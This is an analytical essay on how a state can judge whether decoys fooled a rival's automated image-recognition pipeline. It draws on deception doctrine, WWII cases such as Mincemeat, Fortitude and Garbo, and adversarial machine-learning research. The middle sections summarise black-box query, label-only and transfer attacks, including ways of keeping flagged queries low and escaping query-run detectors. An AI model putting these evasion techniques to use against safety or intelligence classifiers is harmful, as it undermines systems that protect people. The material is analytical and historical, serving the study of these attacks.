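# How an attacker learns whether a deception fooled automated intelligence analysis

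## The problem of deceiving a model that cannot be tested

Military deception means misleading an opponent's decision makers so that they act, or fail to act, in a way that helps the deceiver. Commanders have used it since antiquity, with dummy equipment, feints and planted documents. Today software often examines the evidence before any person does. In this kind of automated pipeline, a model may pick out vehicles in satellite images or summarise intercepted messages, and analysts and commanders work from its output. A state trying to deceive a rival that uses such a pipeline usually cannot test its false evidence on the rival's software beforehand or see the software's output afterwards, so it has to infer from other signs whether the deception worked.

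In this invented example, a state plans to attack in the south of a disputed region and wants its rival to keep an armoured brigade in the north. It sets out twelve inflatable missile launchers in a clearing near the northern border. The state's planners know that the rival runs its satellite images through a recognition model, and they know from the satellite's predictable orbit that it will pass at 10:40. It passes on time, above broken cloud. The planners do not see any label or confidence score from the model. That evening the brigade is still in the north, where it has been all month, and they cannot tell whether the decoys helped keep it there.

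### From sensor to action

Five things have to happen for the decoys to work. The satellite has to photograph the clearing, the model has to label the shapes as launchers, and an analyst has to accept the label and pass it up. The commander then has to conclude that the northern threat justifies keeping the brigade there, and the brigade has to stay put while the southern attack goes in.

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, describes much the same chain with human readers. Channel monitors pick up signals, analysts evaluate them, and "gatekeepers" decide what reaches the leaders. A planted signal can produce the intended reading, but it can also arrive garbled, arrive intact and be misread or dismissed, or never arrive. In an automated pipeline, software does the channel monitor's job and part of the analyst's,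 but the same outcomes are possible.

Cloud may hide the clearing from the sensor, or the operators may have pointed the camera elsewhere. Even if the sensor captures the dummy, one that would convince a human eye may not resemble the launchers in the model's training images. Russian forces in Ukraine have exploited the same weakness to hide real vehicles, by painting trucks with vivid stripes. Todd Humphreys explained in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make the trucks look unlike anything in the classifier's training data. He expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because the classifier's owners can retrain it on pictures of painted trucks. Such updates are a problem for a deceiver who cannot test the model, since a decoy that would have fooled last month's version may fail against this month's, and the owners do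 not announce the change to the other side.

Analysts can receive evidence intact and still reject it. In 1943 the Allies ran a series of deceptions, code-named Cockade, that simulated an invasion of France for early September. The German air force did not come up to fight, and German divisions kept moving to the Eastern Front. Daniel and colleagues report that German intelligence had judged that Britain lacked the resources to invade that summer. The result would have looked much the same from London if the Germans had noticed nothing, but the remedy would then have been more signals rather than a more believable army. For the deception that covered the Normandy landings the next year, the British had 35 to 40 divisions available for a Channel crossing and portrayed about twice as many.

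The quality of the evidence also does not determine how analysts will treat it. The same study cites a survey of ten intelligence windfalls, five genuine and five planted. The recipients accepted all five plants and discounted four of the genuine finds.

The last two steps are less technical. A prudent commander rarely relies on a single expectation, so he may believe the launchers are real and still send half the brigade south. He may also make the decision the deceiver wants, but a day too late for it to matter.

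A failed deception does not reveal which step in this chain went wrong, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose the evidence has an 80% chance of getting through each of the five steps, provided it got through the step before. The whole deception then works about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If it fails and the brigade drives south, the model is at fault in only 24% of cases. The sensor accounts for 30%, and the analyst, the commander and the brigade's own movements for the other 46%. A deceiver who responds by reshaping the decoys to suit the model therefore has about a three-in-four chance of trying to fix a step that had not failed.

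### See, think, do

The U.S. Army's field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) reduces deception to three questions: what does the enemy detect, does that lead the enemy to believe what the deceiver wants, and has the enemy decided to do, or not do, something as a result? Planners work through these questions in reverse, starting with the action they want, then asking what the enemy would have to think to take it, and finally deciding what to show. The Federation of American Scientists has pointed out that classified publications cover specific applications, so the public manual is a better guide to principles than to practice.

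In the manual, the deception target is the decision maker whose action the deceiver wants to change, here the rival's commander. A conduit is a path by which information reaches that person, such as a satellite, a spy or a newspaper. The U.S. Army also calls any point in a conduit that aggregates information, synthesises it or adds bias a "filter". A recognition model that turns a photograph into the line "12 launchers" fits that definition well, but it is hard to classify as either seeing or thinking because it registers the decoys and interprets them in one operation.

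There are two kinds of evidence about whether a deception is working. Conduit feedback is evidence that the conduits received the false information, processed it and passed it on. Target feedback is evidence that the decision maker is acting on it or preparing to. In the invented case, an intercepted report listing twelve launchers in the clearing would be conduit feedback. It would show that the false evidence had passed through the sensor and the model, and perhaps the analyst, but not what the commander made of it. If the brigade began to dig defensive positions facing the clearing, that would be target feedback. It would be evidence about the commander's actions, which are what the deceiver cares about, but would not show which evidence had persuaded the commander or whether the model had played any part.

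Filters make conduit feedback harder to interpret than this example suggests. Suppose the intercepted report refers only to "increased launcher activity in the northern sector". That sentence may be based on the decoys, on real launchers thirty kilometres away, or on both. The U.S. Army concedes that predicting how a filter will combine one observation with others is "subjective at best", and that the enemy's expected reaction may sometimes be the only confirmation that the evidence arrived.

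### Baselines and late answers

Neither kind of feedback means much without a baseline of what the target was doing, or would have done, without the deception. The U.S. Army requires planners to establish one before the deception begins, from a survey, an estimate or the state of affairs at a chosen date, because a staff without one cannot tell what has changed. The brigade in the invented case was in the north before the decoys went out and was still there afterwards, so the deceiver cannot tell from its position whether the decoys worked. They may have achieved something if its commander had planned to move it that week and then cancelled the order, but they achieved nothing if he never planned to move it.

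A baseline like the Army's records what the rival was doing. To judge many deceptions, an attacker also needs to know what the rival would have done otherwise, which is much harder to find out. The Army advises planners that it is generally easier to maintain a target's existing belief than to change it (it calls this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general). Deceptions that reinforce what the enemy already thinks are therefore often the most likely to work, but their effect is also the hardest to detect because they produce little visible change. Daniel and colleagues regarded them as among the most common deceptions and the hardest to evaluate, since nobody can know for sure whether the target would have stayed wrong without them.

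Claims about current wars have the same problem. In a report covered by Stars and Stripes (2026), analysts at the Modern War Institute at West Point credit deception techniques with enabling Ukraine's Patriot air-defence units to survive more than three years of Russian surveillance and attack. They may well be right, but survival has many causes, and it does not show how many of those units Russia would have hit without decoys.

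The answer may also come too late to use. The U.S. Army warns that a shift in the enemy's thinking sometimes becomes visible only at the moment when the plan depends on it. Its strongest warning applies when intelligence staff do not support the deception closely and planners have not worked out what to measure. The commander may then not learn whether the deception worked until the enemy's action or inaction turns against friendly forces. In the invented case, that would be the morning of the southern attack. Given this risk, it makes sense that the manual also forbids making an operation's success depend on the success of a deception.

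How long a deceiver waits to learn whether a deception worked depends a good deal on the action it wants from the target. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise in the Gobi Desert in which the Red side scattered decoy guns across the range. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting took them for real artillery, and Blue's guns gave away their own positions by firing. Exercise control then halted play and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units. In wartime there would be no exercise control to reveal the result, but a Red commander would still get clear feedback from seeing shells land on his decoys. He could not tell, though, whether the software had mistaken the decoys for guns or had given an uncertain result that a human overruled. When the aim is for a brigade to do nothing, the deceiver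 does not have even shellfire as evidence.

### The model as a conduit

Fooling the model is therefore only a step toward a successful deception. The U.S. Army normally treats the enemy's intelligence and reconnaissance systems as a route to the target of a deception, not as the target itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff take the same position in their 2017 publication on military deception, and sum it up in a diagram with the words "Target must act, not just think." Daniel and colleagues distinguish the immediate aim of shaping the target's beliefs from the intermediate aim of influencing its actions and the final aim of benefiting from them. They complain that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first aim. A mislabelled image has not achieved even that, because it has not yet changed what any decision maker believes.

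With these made-up numbers, the chance that the whole deception works would rise from 33% to 41% if the model labelled the decoys as launchers every time and nothing else changed. Most of the uncertainty comes from other steps. The gain would be larger if the rival's analysts and commanders accepted the model's labels without much checking, since the later steps would then fail less often.

An exception to the doctrine is the category the Army calls deception in support of operations security, which feeds confusing indicators to foreign intelligence services to protect secrets and does not aim at any specific enemy action. The Modern War Institute has argued for using it to protect air-defence units. In this category, misleading the pipeline is almost the whole aim. But planners who have named no enemy action have less to watch for, so they depend even more on conduit feedback, the kind that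 filters obscure.

### What a query would return

Researchers who attack machine-learning models can often avoid much of this guesswork by using black-box queries, in which they send inputs to a model whose insides are hidden and see its outputs. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, describes this kind of access as what a customer of a cloud service might have, with outputs that may be bare labels or may include the model's confidence. It calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces readily available for normal use. That reasoning does not apply to a rival's intelligence software, which offers outsiders no such interface. An attacker can use the decoys in the clearing to give the software an input, but cannot see the output.

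Chinese military analysts, according to Defense One, urge planners to test how an enemy's algorithms make decisions. Without access to those algorithms, the nearest substitute is a surrogate model, which the attacker can test in place of the one it cannot reach. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a deceptive input on a surrogate model, then uses it against another model without querying that model. The planners in the invented case could try pictures of their decoys on their own recognition model. They would learn how their model reacts, but would be guessing that the rival's reacts the same way.

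Public remarks sometimes give an attacker part of the answer. Images from 2023 showed Russian military aircraft with tyres laid on their wings. The next year, RFE/RL reports, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a discussion that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on it. That is useful to know, but it describes models in general and does not reveal how any particular pipeline classified any particular aircraft.

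A deceiver who can query a model sees at once what output a particular input produces, and can then change the input slightly and try again. Other signals include an intercepted assessment, a question the rival asks one of its spies, and a rival brigade that stays where it is. Each may carry some of the same information, but usually later and mixed with the effects of other causes. Which advantages of a query can these signals offer, and how far can a deceiver trust them?

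## What direct queries let an attacker do

An attacker who can query a model does not need to understand how it works. The attacker makes a small change to an input, keeps it if the output moves toward the result they want, and otherwise discards it and tries another. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes this sort of random search, also called hill climbing, as common in query-based attacks.

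In a hypothetical attack, a classifier labels a photograph "truck" with 92% confidence. The attacker brightens a few pixels and the confidence falls to 90%, so the attacker keeps the change. Darkening another spot raises the confidence to 93%, so the attacker undoes that change. After enough rounds, the classifier ranks another label above "truck" and misidentifies the picture, though a person may see little difference between the original and the final version.

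*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) builds on a method that adds a change to an image and, if that does not help, subtracts it instead. The attack also uses a surrogate model to suggest which pixels are likely to matter, and keeps retraining the surrogate on the real model's outputs. An attacker can carry over what it learns from one input to the next. On 1,000 new images, the retrained surrogate cut the average number of queries against one classifier from 183 to 151.

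### Scores and labels

The truck example works because the attacker can see the confidence score. The score shows whether a change helped even when the label stays the same, so almost every query gives the attacker information about what to try next. If the model returned only a label, the attacker would see "truck" at both 92% and 55% confidence and could not tell that the changes were making progress.

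The attacker can get round this by starting from a picture that the model already gets wrong and moving it step by step towards the original until the label flips back. The flip point serves as a substitute score, because the attacker can try a different route and see whether the wrong label survives closer to the original. The drawback is that finding the flip to within a thousandth of the distance takes about ten queries, even if the attacker halves the remaining gap each time, whereas reading a score takes one. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks* accordingly rates attacks that use scores as generally stronger.

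Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) write in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that it is unclear whether any security-critical system would return its scores. If an attacker ever saw an intelligence pipeline's output, it would probably look more like a label, such as the line "12 launchers" in a report.

### How many queries an attack takes

The number of queries an attack needs has fallen a great deal. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, one early label-only attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. In 2020, Yang and colleagues reported an attack with access to scores that needed an average of 243.8, 178.7 and 145.5 queries against three standard image classifiers (Inception-V3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16). It fooled each classifier on more than 99% of test images, and the averages exclude the few failures.

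Six years later, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets similar figures from labels alone. It fooled a ResNet-50 on all 200 test images, with an average of 180 queries and a median of 39. With a limit of 50 queries per image, it succeeded on 55%. Against four commercial image-labelling services, run by Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of images with about 20 queries on average. The later attack had less information than the 2020 one, but the two studies limited the size of the changes in different ways, so the figures of 178.7 and 180 queries are not directly comparable.

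In all these results, any wrong label counts as a success. That would be enough for a state that wants to hide a truck. The planners with the inflatable launchers have a harder problem because they need the model to give one particular wrong answer. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both aims with a label-only attack and a limit of 5,000 queries per image. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the attack caused some error on 94% of images but produced a chosen label on only 40%. The real gap is wider, since the tests with a chosen label allowed changes to the image more than six times as large.

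These numbers depend heavily on how the attacker and the owner prepare. The 40% rose to 77% when Yuan and colleagues gave the attack 30 sample pictures of the wanted class instead of one. The owner can train the model on deceptive examples in advance (adversarial training), which is a strong defence. On a set of small images, it cut the attack's success rate at producing a chosen label from 81% to 6%.

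### Aircraft seen from above

Most of this research uses photographs of animals and household objects. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to a satellite pipeline. It attacked three detectors trained to find objects in aerial and satellite images, aiming to make them miss aircraft. The attack placed four plain coloured squares on each of 407 aircraft in 100 images, and used the detectors' answers to adjust the squares' positions and colours over up to 100 rounds.

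The detectors missed 1% to 5% of the aircraft with no interference, 3% to 11% with random noise, and 71% to 95% with the coloured squares that Guo and colleagues had tuned using queries. This suggests that just putting something on the aircraft achieves little, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the query feedback, because noise and coloured squares are different kinds of interference.

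They also cut the squares out of coloured paper, stuck them on four metal model aircraft and photographed the models from a fixed position. The one detector they tried missed all four. The test was small and the conditions were favourable. Guo and colleagues warn that a change in viewpoint, scale or camera position can spoil the effect, and an attacker can't expect a satellite's camera to stay still. The result also concerns hiding real aircraft, so the planners in the invented case can't use it to judge how easily they could get a detector to accept dummies.

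### Why queries are so useful

A query is useful to an attacker because its answer is immediate, caused by the input, repeatable, private and obtained with few resources. Without any one of these properties, the attacker's search for a deception that works would slow down or fail.

The most obvious advantage is speed. At one query a second, Liu and colleagues' average of 180 queries takes three minutes. If each answer had to wait for a daily satellite pass, the same search would take about six months, and the rival might well have retrained its model by then.

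Direct queries also let an attacker identify what caused a change in the score, which is probably the more important advantage. If the attacker alters one patch of an image and the score drops, the patch must be the cause, because nothing else changed. Causes are harder to identify between satellite passes, when the weather, the sun's angle and the rival's own plans can all change.

Because queries can be repeated, the attacker can submit the untouched picture, then the altered one, then the untouched one again, and see what the model would have done without the deception. A deception involving a brigade doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody can run the month again without the decoys. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes defences that add random noise to queries or to the model's internal workings, which makes small differences between answers harder to trust.

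Queries cost less than inflatable launchers, but they can still be expensive. Liu and colleagues tested only one rival method on the commercial services because the calls cost so much. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) notes that providers often cap the number of queries in a given period. These caps can hinder label-only attacks that aim for a chosen label, which generally need 10,000 to 50,000 queries.

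Privacy means the attacker can fail many times without the deception target finding out. Privacy is the least reliable of the five, because an attack produces a run of near-identical inputs that the model's owner can look for. The detection system in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) identified such runs after an average of 20 queries on small images and 45 on ImageNet. However, a randomised version of Liu and colleagues' attack escaped an older detector, Blacklight, every time, while Blacklight caught the competing attacks at least 95% of the time.

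### When a rejected query is expensive

Counting queries treats them all as equally costly, and Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems whose job is to catch bad inputs. A social media site's filter is their main example. Uploading a harmless picture costs almost nothing, but a picture that the filter flags can lead to a suspended account. They therefore add up the cost of an attack in two parts:

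total cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

They estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that a flagged upload uses up one thousand to ten thousand times as much of an attacker's resources as an ordinary one. Existing attacks do badly by this measure because the model flagged at least half of the queries in each of the six cases they examined, and in one it flagged 3,843 out of 4,555.

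An attacker can have fewer queries flagged, while making more queries overall, by approaching the model's boundary from the accepted side in small steps. The idea comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Halving the range each time takes the fewest drops but breaks an egg on about half of them, while going up one floor at a time takes far more drops but breaks only one egg. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the small-step approach reduced the typical number of flagged queries from 172 to 79, while the total rose from 225 to 311. If a site restricted accounts after seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea to any relative weighting of flagged and total queries.

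A failed deception resembles a flagged query. An analyst who recognises the launchers as dummies learns that someone wants the rival to look north, and may examine the next set of launchers more closely. But the planners cannot easily use the egg-dropper's solution, because it requires hundreds of harmless attempts. Someone whose upload is blocked also usually finds out, whereas a rival that spots a decoy has good reason to keep quiet, so the planners may not know that their deception failed and made the rival more suspicious.

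### Attacking with no queries at all

Without queries, an attacker can still try a transfer attack. *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) showed that this can work on satellite and aerial images. Different networks tend to extract similar features in their first layers, so Xu and Ghamisi designed image changes that disrupt those features in a surrogate network. The altered images fooled most of the networks they tested, and making them required no information about those networks. Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks are perfectly stealthy during preparation, because the attacker sends nothing to the target model, but that their success is limited.

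In Yang and colleagues' 2020 tests, a transfer attack alone succeeded on between 44% and 69% of images, depending on the classifier. Combining it with queries raised the success rate to between 97% and nearly 100%.

Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, give a recent set of figures for attacks that alter only about a tenth of an image's pixels. They built every attack on the same surrogate, a ResNet-50. Several standard methods fooled the surrogate almost 100% of the time but managed no more than about 20% on average against five other convolutional networks, the family of image models to which ResNet-50 belongs. The best method averaged 42% against those five. Against five transformers, a newer family with a different design, it averaged 13%. Its results against the individual models were:

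| Target model | Family | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 74% |
| DenseNet-161 | Convolutional | 63% |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 38% |
| TNT-Small | Transformer | 24% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | Convolutional | 22% |
| ViT-Small | Transformer | 17% |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 14% |
| Twins-Small | Transformer | 10% |
| DeiT-Small | Transformer | 10% |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer | 7% |

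The highest success rate is against a close relative of the surrogate, which suggests that similar design helps. Training matters at least as much. Djilani and colleagues report that the success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence published in 2020 that relies on adversarial training. Using surrogates that were also adversarially trained raised success rates against hardened models by an average of 6.49 percentage points, but this only helps an attacker who has guessed how the rival trained its model.

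A defence that makes a model harder to attack directly can also leave it vulnerable to an attacker with no access to it. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers by rewarding correct answers instead of using the standard method. This raised one small network's accuracy from 5% to 56% under direct attack by someone with full access. But deceptive images built on conventionally trained models still transferred well to the new ones.

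For a deceiver, the spread is a bigger problem than the low average. Song and Jung's best method fooled its own surrogate 83% of the time, and the attacker would see the same rate whether the rival used the model at the top of the table or the one at the bottom. In the five-step chain from the invented case, with the other four steps at 80%, the whole deception has a 30% chance of working if the chance of fooling the model is 74%, but only a 3% chance if it is 7%. These rates come from subtle changes to digital images, and an inflatable launcher that simply looks like a launcher may well transfer better.

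A few answers from the target model can greatly help an attacker who otherwise has only a surrogate. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* used a surrogate to supply the starting point for a label-only query attack, which cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the test images needed 12 queries or fewer.

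## Intercepted and leaked assessments

A state that cannot query its rival's software may still obtain reports the rival wrote after using it, for instance by intercepting them or paying someone to copy them. Of all the indirect signals, these reports come closest to showing the model's output. However, analysts have usually reworked that output, and the attacker cannot choose which evidence the reports discuss.

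The best channel of this kind on record is Ultra, the intelligence that the Allies obtained in the Second World War by deciphering German and other Axis messages. German intelligence relied on collectors, analysts and commanders rather than recognition models, and British deceivers needed to know how far along that chain a false report had travelled. Bacon's *Second World War Deception* examines six large deceptions, three by the British and Americans and three by the Soviets. It lists seven reasons for their success, including superior feedback and control of the enemy's main sources of information. Britain had both, so it is hard to say how much Ultra would have helped a deceiver who could intercept messages but did not control the enemy's sources.

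### Following a false report to Berlin

Many of the false reports from Britain went through double agents, spies the Germans thought were theirs but the British controlled. An agent sent his report by radio or in secret ink to the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, often at its station in Madrid. The station enciphered the report on an Enigma machine and radioed it to Berlin. Berlin assessed it and sent other headquarters what seemed useful, again often by radio. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, calls this a "closed loop" because the British could read the onward messages and compare them with what they had planted. The agent could then disown a story the Germans doubted or add to one they believed.

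The feedback loop was fast by the standards of intelligence work. Radio operators took down the Morse code and motorcycle couriers carried it to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. FCDO Services' *Decoding D-Day* says that the British could intercept, record and decrypt a message within three hours. At three hours per query, the 180 queries that Liu and colleagues' attack needs on average would take more than three weeks, even if the Germans had commented on every report.

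The clearest evidence on record that a deception had worked came by accident. Before the British recruited him, Juan Pujol, a Spaniard living in Lisbon, used a guidebook to invent reports from England for the Abwehr. The British could see from Madrid's messages that Berlin trusted this unknown agent more and more. Tavares reports that Ultra then showed the German U-boat command preparing to intercept a large convoy that Pujol had invented, supposedly sailing from Liverpool to Malta.

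Because no real source could have reported that convoy, the British could tell exactly which report had caused the preparations, and that it had passed through every step in between. A false detail that appears nowhere else works as a tracer. The intercepted line about "increased launcher activity" in the invented case contains no tracer. If the planners had given their dummies a distinctive feature and the report had mentioned it, they would know much more about what had caused the report.

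Ultra was also useful before a deception began. According to an NSA history note, it sometimes showed what the Germans already expected, and planners used this to work out the details of their false information. For example, when decrypts revealed which forces the Germans believed were in Scotland, the double agents reported those forces. This probably made the reports easier to believe, but it also made the feedback less informative, as with any deception that reinforces an existing belief.

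### Forwarding is not believing

A decrypt from Madrid to Berlin proves that the Madrid station received a report and chose to send it on. This conduit feedback is weaker evidence than it looks because the station had its own reasons for forwarding reports. The historian David Kenyon, quoted in Coldspur's history blog post *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, writes that Abwehr outstations sent Berlin any snippet they could get to justify their salaries and expense accounts. He warns that a report the Abwehr believed did not necessarily convince the high command or influence German policy. The Abwehr's head, Admiral Canaris, reportedly told one of his officers that he did not care whether the British controlled every German agent in Britain, as long as he could tell the high command that he had agents there.

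An office like that would probably have forwarded a report whether it was good or bad. A message in which the high command repeats the story is much better evidence, and an order that moves troops is better still.

The British also could not intercept everything. One of their double agents, code-named Tate, reported to Hamburg, which passed his messages to Berlin by land-line. By October 1943, his MI5 controllers doubted that the Germans took him seriously, since they had sent him only 14 messages in six months. In December, the committee that supervised the double agents considered whether the Germans had found him out, and it didn't judge him safe again until April. According to Coldspur, a postwar interrogation of the German officer who had trained Tate's group showed that Berlin had doubted Tate, but the officer had ignored the warnings and kept in contact. If Hamburg had forwarded Tate's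 reports by radio, decrypts might have revealed this disagreement while it was going on.

All this depended on the Germans continuing to trust Enigma. Coldspur notes that they did so partly because they read some British codes and never saw a signal that referred to the contents of an Enigma message. A deceiver who reacts too obviously to intercepted messages can lose access to them.

### Operation Mincemeat

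In the spring of 1943, the Allies were preparing to invade Sicily and wanted the Germans to defend other places. British intelligence dressed a corpse as a military courier and left it in the sea off Spain with letters about future operations. One letter presented Sicily as the diversion and Greece as a real target. Ewen Montagu, the naval officer who ran the operation, saw that the Germans could then dismiss genuine intelligence about Sicily as an Allied trick. Another letter, which introduced the supposed courier to the commander of the Mediterranean Fleet, contained a joke about sardines to hint at Sardinia. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* describes both letters.

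The British then received three kinds of evidence, each from a later stage of the deception. The first was the letters themselves, which Spain returned after about two weeks. According to Damn Interesting's *Mincemeat and the Imaginary Man*, a microscope examination showed that someone had opened and resealed them. That ruled out the most basic failure, in which nobody reads the planted documents, but it could not show whether the contents had reached Berlin or what anyone there thought of them.

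History of War's *Operation Mincemeat* reports that on 14 May Bletchley Park decoded a message in which the Germans said they had "absolutely reliable" information about Allied landings in the western and eastern Mediterranean. The message named Kalamata and Cape Araxos, two places on the Greek coast that were also in the planted letter. Like Pujol's convoy, the place names pointed to the source, since it is hard to see where else the Germans could have found that pair. The decrypt therefore showed what the Germans had concluded and much of the reason why. It came about two weeks after the British put the body in the water and eight weeks before the landings, so there was still time to use it.

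London told Churchill that Operation Mincemeat had completely fooled the Germans. Montagu was more cautious, because although the first messages persuaded him that he had convinced German intelligence, he still wondered whether its officers would convince the general staff.

Evidence about the commanders came from what they did. Two days before the 14 May decrypt, the Germans had made the defence of Sardinia and the Peloponnese their top priority in the Mediterranean. They moved the 1st Panzer Division from France to Greece, and even after the Allies landed in Sicily they still expected Greece to be next. History of War says only that the division moved "probably as a result". That caution seems right, because Mincemeat was part of a wider deception called Barclay, which also pointed towards the Balkans, and Hitler had his own reasons to worry about the region. The evidence linking the letter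 to the division's move is less specific than the place names that link it to the German assessment.

### Fortitude South

Fortitude South, the deception that covered the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944, was harder to carry out because it had to keep working after the invasion began. It was meant to convince the Germans that the main landing would come in the Pas de Calais, further up the French coast, and, once troops had landed in Normandy, that those landings were only a diversion. Its centrepiece was a largely fictional American army group in south-east England under General Patton.

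The Germans badly overestimated Allied strength. Tavares writes that the Abwehr counted 55 divisions in Britain in January 1944, when there were 37, and 79 in May, when there were 52. Both estimates were about 50% too high. He also cites a high-command estimate that as many as 90 divisions were available for the invasion, when the true number was 44.

A wrong estimate does not prove that a deception worked, as the January figure shows. That same month, the Allies approved Bodyguard, their overall deception plan for 1944. The plan, reprinted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *George John Dasch*, was meant to make the forces in Britain look weaker than they were, so that an invasion before late summer would seem impossible. The Germans instead overestimated those forces. This later became very useful to the Allies, because a second landing was believable only if they had divisions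 to spare. But anyone who had judged Bodyguard in January by whether the German numbers were wrong would have counted it as a success, even though the Germans had not accepted its story.

The clearest view of Hitler's own beliefs came from Hiroshi Oshima, Japan's ambassador in Berlin, who talked with Hitler in late May 1944 and reported the conversation to Tokyo in a cipher that the Americans could read. Hitler had told him that the Allies had about 80 divisions ready in Britain and that, after some diversions, they would attack across the Strait of Dover. Allied codebreakers had the report within days, before the landings. Evidence that comes almost directly from the target of a deception is very rare, but this report could not show that the double agents had given Hitler this idea. MI5's *Agent GARBO* acknowledges that he had thought all along that the Pas de Calais was the most likely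 landing place.

### Garbo's message of 9 June

By 1944, Pujol was in London, working for MI5 under the code name Garbo, and he and his case officer had invented 27 sub-agents. Shortly after midnight on 9 June, three days into the invasion, Garbo's radio began sending a message that took just over two hours to transmit. In it, Garbo argued that Normandy was a diversion, since large forces in south-east England had not moved, and that the decisive attack would probably come in the Pas de Calais. What happened to the message afterwards is unusually well documented.

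| Time | What happened | How the British could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Just after midnight, 9 June | Garbo's radio starts sending | They sent it themselves |
| Mid-morning, 9 June | Madrid radios a version to Berlin | Decrypt |
| By 10 p.m., 9 June | General Jodl, the chief of operations, gives Hitler a copy | Captured German documents |
| By 7.30 a.m., 10 June | Hitler cancels orders to reinforce Normandy, which halts the 1st SS Panzer Division | The division's absence, and later German records |

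Tavares gives the last two times. The decrypt of the second step survives, and Kelly's BBC article, *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler*, includes a translation. Madrid addressed the message to a senior officer, probably Jodl, and asked him to involve another person, whose code name the British could not identify. The message then repeats Garbo's argument that the landings were a "red herring" and a claim that 75 divisions had been in England before the invasion.

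The decrypt does not establish that German intelligence had fallen for the ruse, although the final version of the article, on BBC News, says it revealed this. The text contains Garbo's argument and an indication that Madrid thought it important, but no German opinion of the argument. If the codebreakers took three hours, they could have read the message by early afternoon, well before Hitler received his copy. At that point he had probably not seen the report, so the decrypt could not have shown whether he believed it.

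Hitler stopped an armoured division within about a day and a half of Garbo's false report, which in effect told him to do so. The timing looks like strong evidence that the deception worked, but similar reports also reached Berlin from two sources MI5 did not control. Tavares notes that one from Stockholm, attributed to a source called Josephine, had reached the same conclusion as Garbo's, and that a second German agent there predicted further landings in Norway and Denmark.

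Karl-Heinz Krämer, an Abwehr officer in Stockholm, used the label Josephine for one or more of his informants. He sent much of his material to Berlin by land-line in a teleprinter cipher, and Coldspur's *JOSEPHINE & ISTOC* concludes that Bletchley Park had no direct access to it until the end of 1944. An analyst relying on Bletchley's decrypts in June would therefore have seen Garbo's message go to Berlin and the tanks stop, but not the other report that might have stopped them. A deceiver who can read only some of the target's sources will tend to overestimate the influence of those sources.

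### How many divisions did the deception hold?

Accounts of Fortitude South often measure its success by counting the German divisions that stayed near Calais, but the counts vary widely. MI5 says the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions there through July and August because they expected an invasion. The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies* says they "diverted" 22 divisions to the area. Tavares says seven divisions that could have attacked in Normandy stayed behind, while four armoured or motorised ones got through.

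The larger figures count all the divisions that were there, including those that would have been there without the deception. An official dispatch in The Gazette records that the German Fifteenth Army was already responsible for the Pas de Calais and Flanders before the invasion. Many of its divisions would have been there even if nobody had invented Patton's army group, so "diverted" is the wrong word for them. Tavares's figure of seven is closer to measuring the deception's effect, but it is right only if those divisions would otherwise have left.

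The historian Mary Kathryn Barbier doubts that assumption. According to HistoryNet, she argues that Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that the Fifteenth Army probably could not have reached Normandy in time, even if the high command wanted it there. She also points out that the Germans had expected the landing near Calais from the start. In *British Double Agents and Operation Fortitude*, Maxmin (2016) reports that she blames disputes among the German generals for the state of the Normandy defences and thinks the invasion would have succeeded without the deception. Maxmin sides with Michael Howard and Ben Macintyre, who consider Fortitude vital.

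The best evidence against Barbier's view is that some German commanders wanted to move divisions to Normandy and others stopped them. MI5 reports that Field Marshal Rundstedt, the commander in the west, overruled Rommel's proposal to bring divisions from the Pas de Calais. Hitler's cancelled order is a similar case. Both suggest that fear of a second landing had some effect in June, when the beachhead was most vulnerable. Neither shows how quickly the divisions would have arrived, which is the subject of Barbier's point about the railways. The deception probably delayed some important reinforcements, but nobody can reliably estimate how many.

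### What the German records added

Norman Holmes Pearson, an American wartime counterintelligence officer, wrote in his foreword to Masterman (1972), *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, that watching how the enemy received and discussed a report was "the test of any plan of deception". After the war, the Allies could check their impressions against German intelligence records. Pearson says this was one of their first aims, and that the records gave the British no reason to lose confidence.

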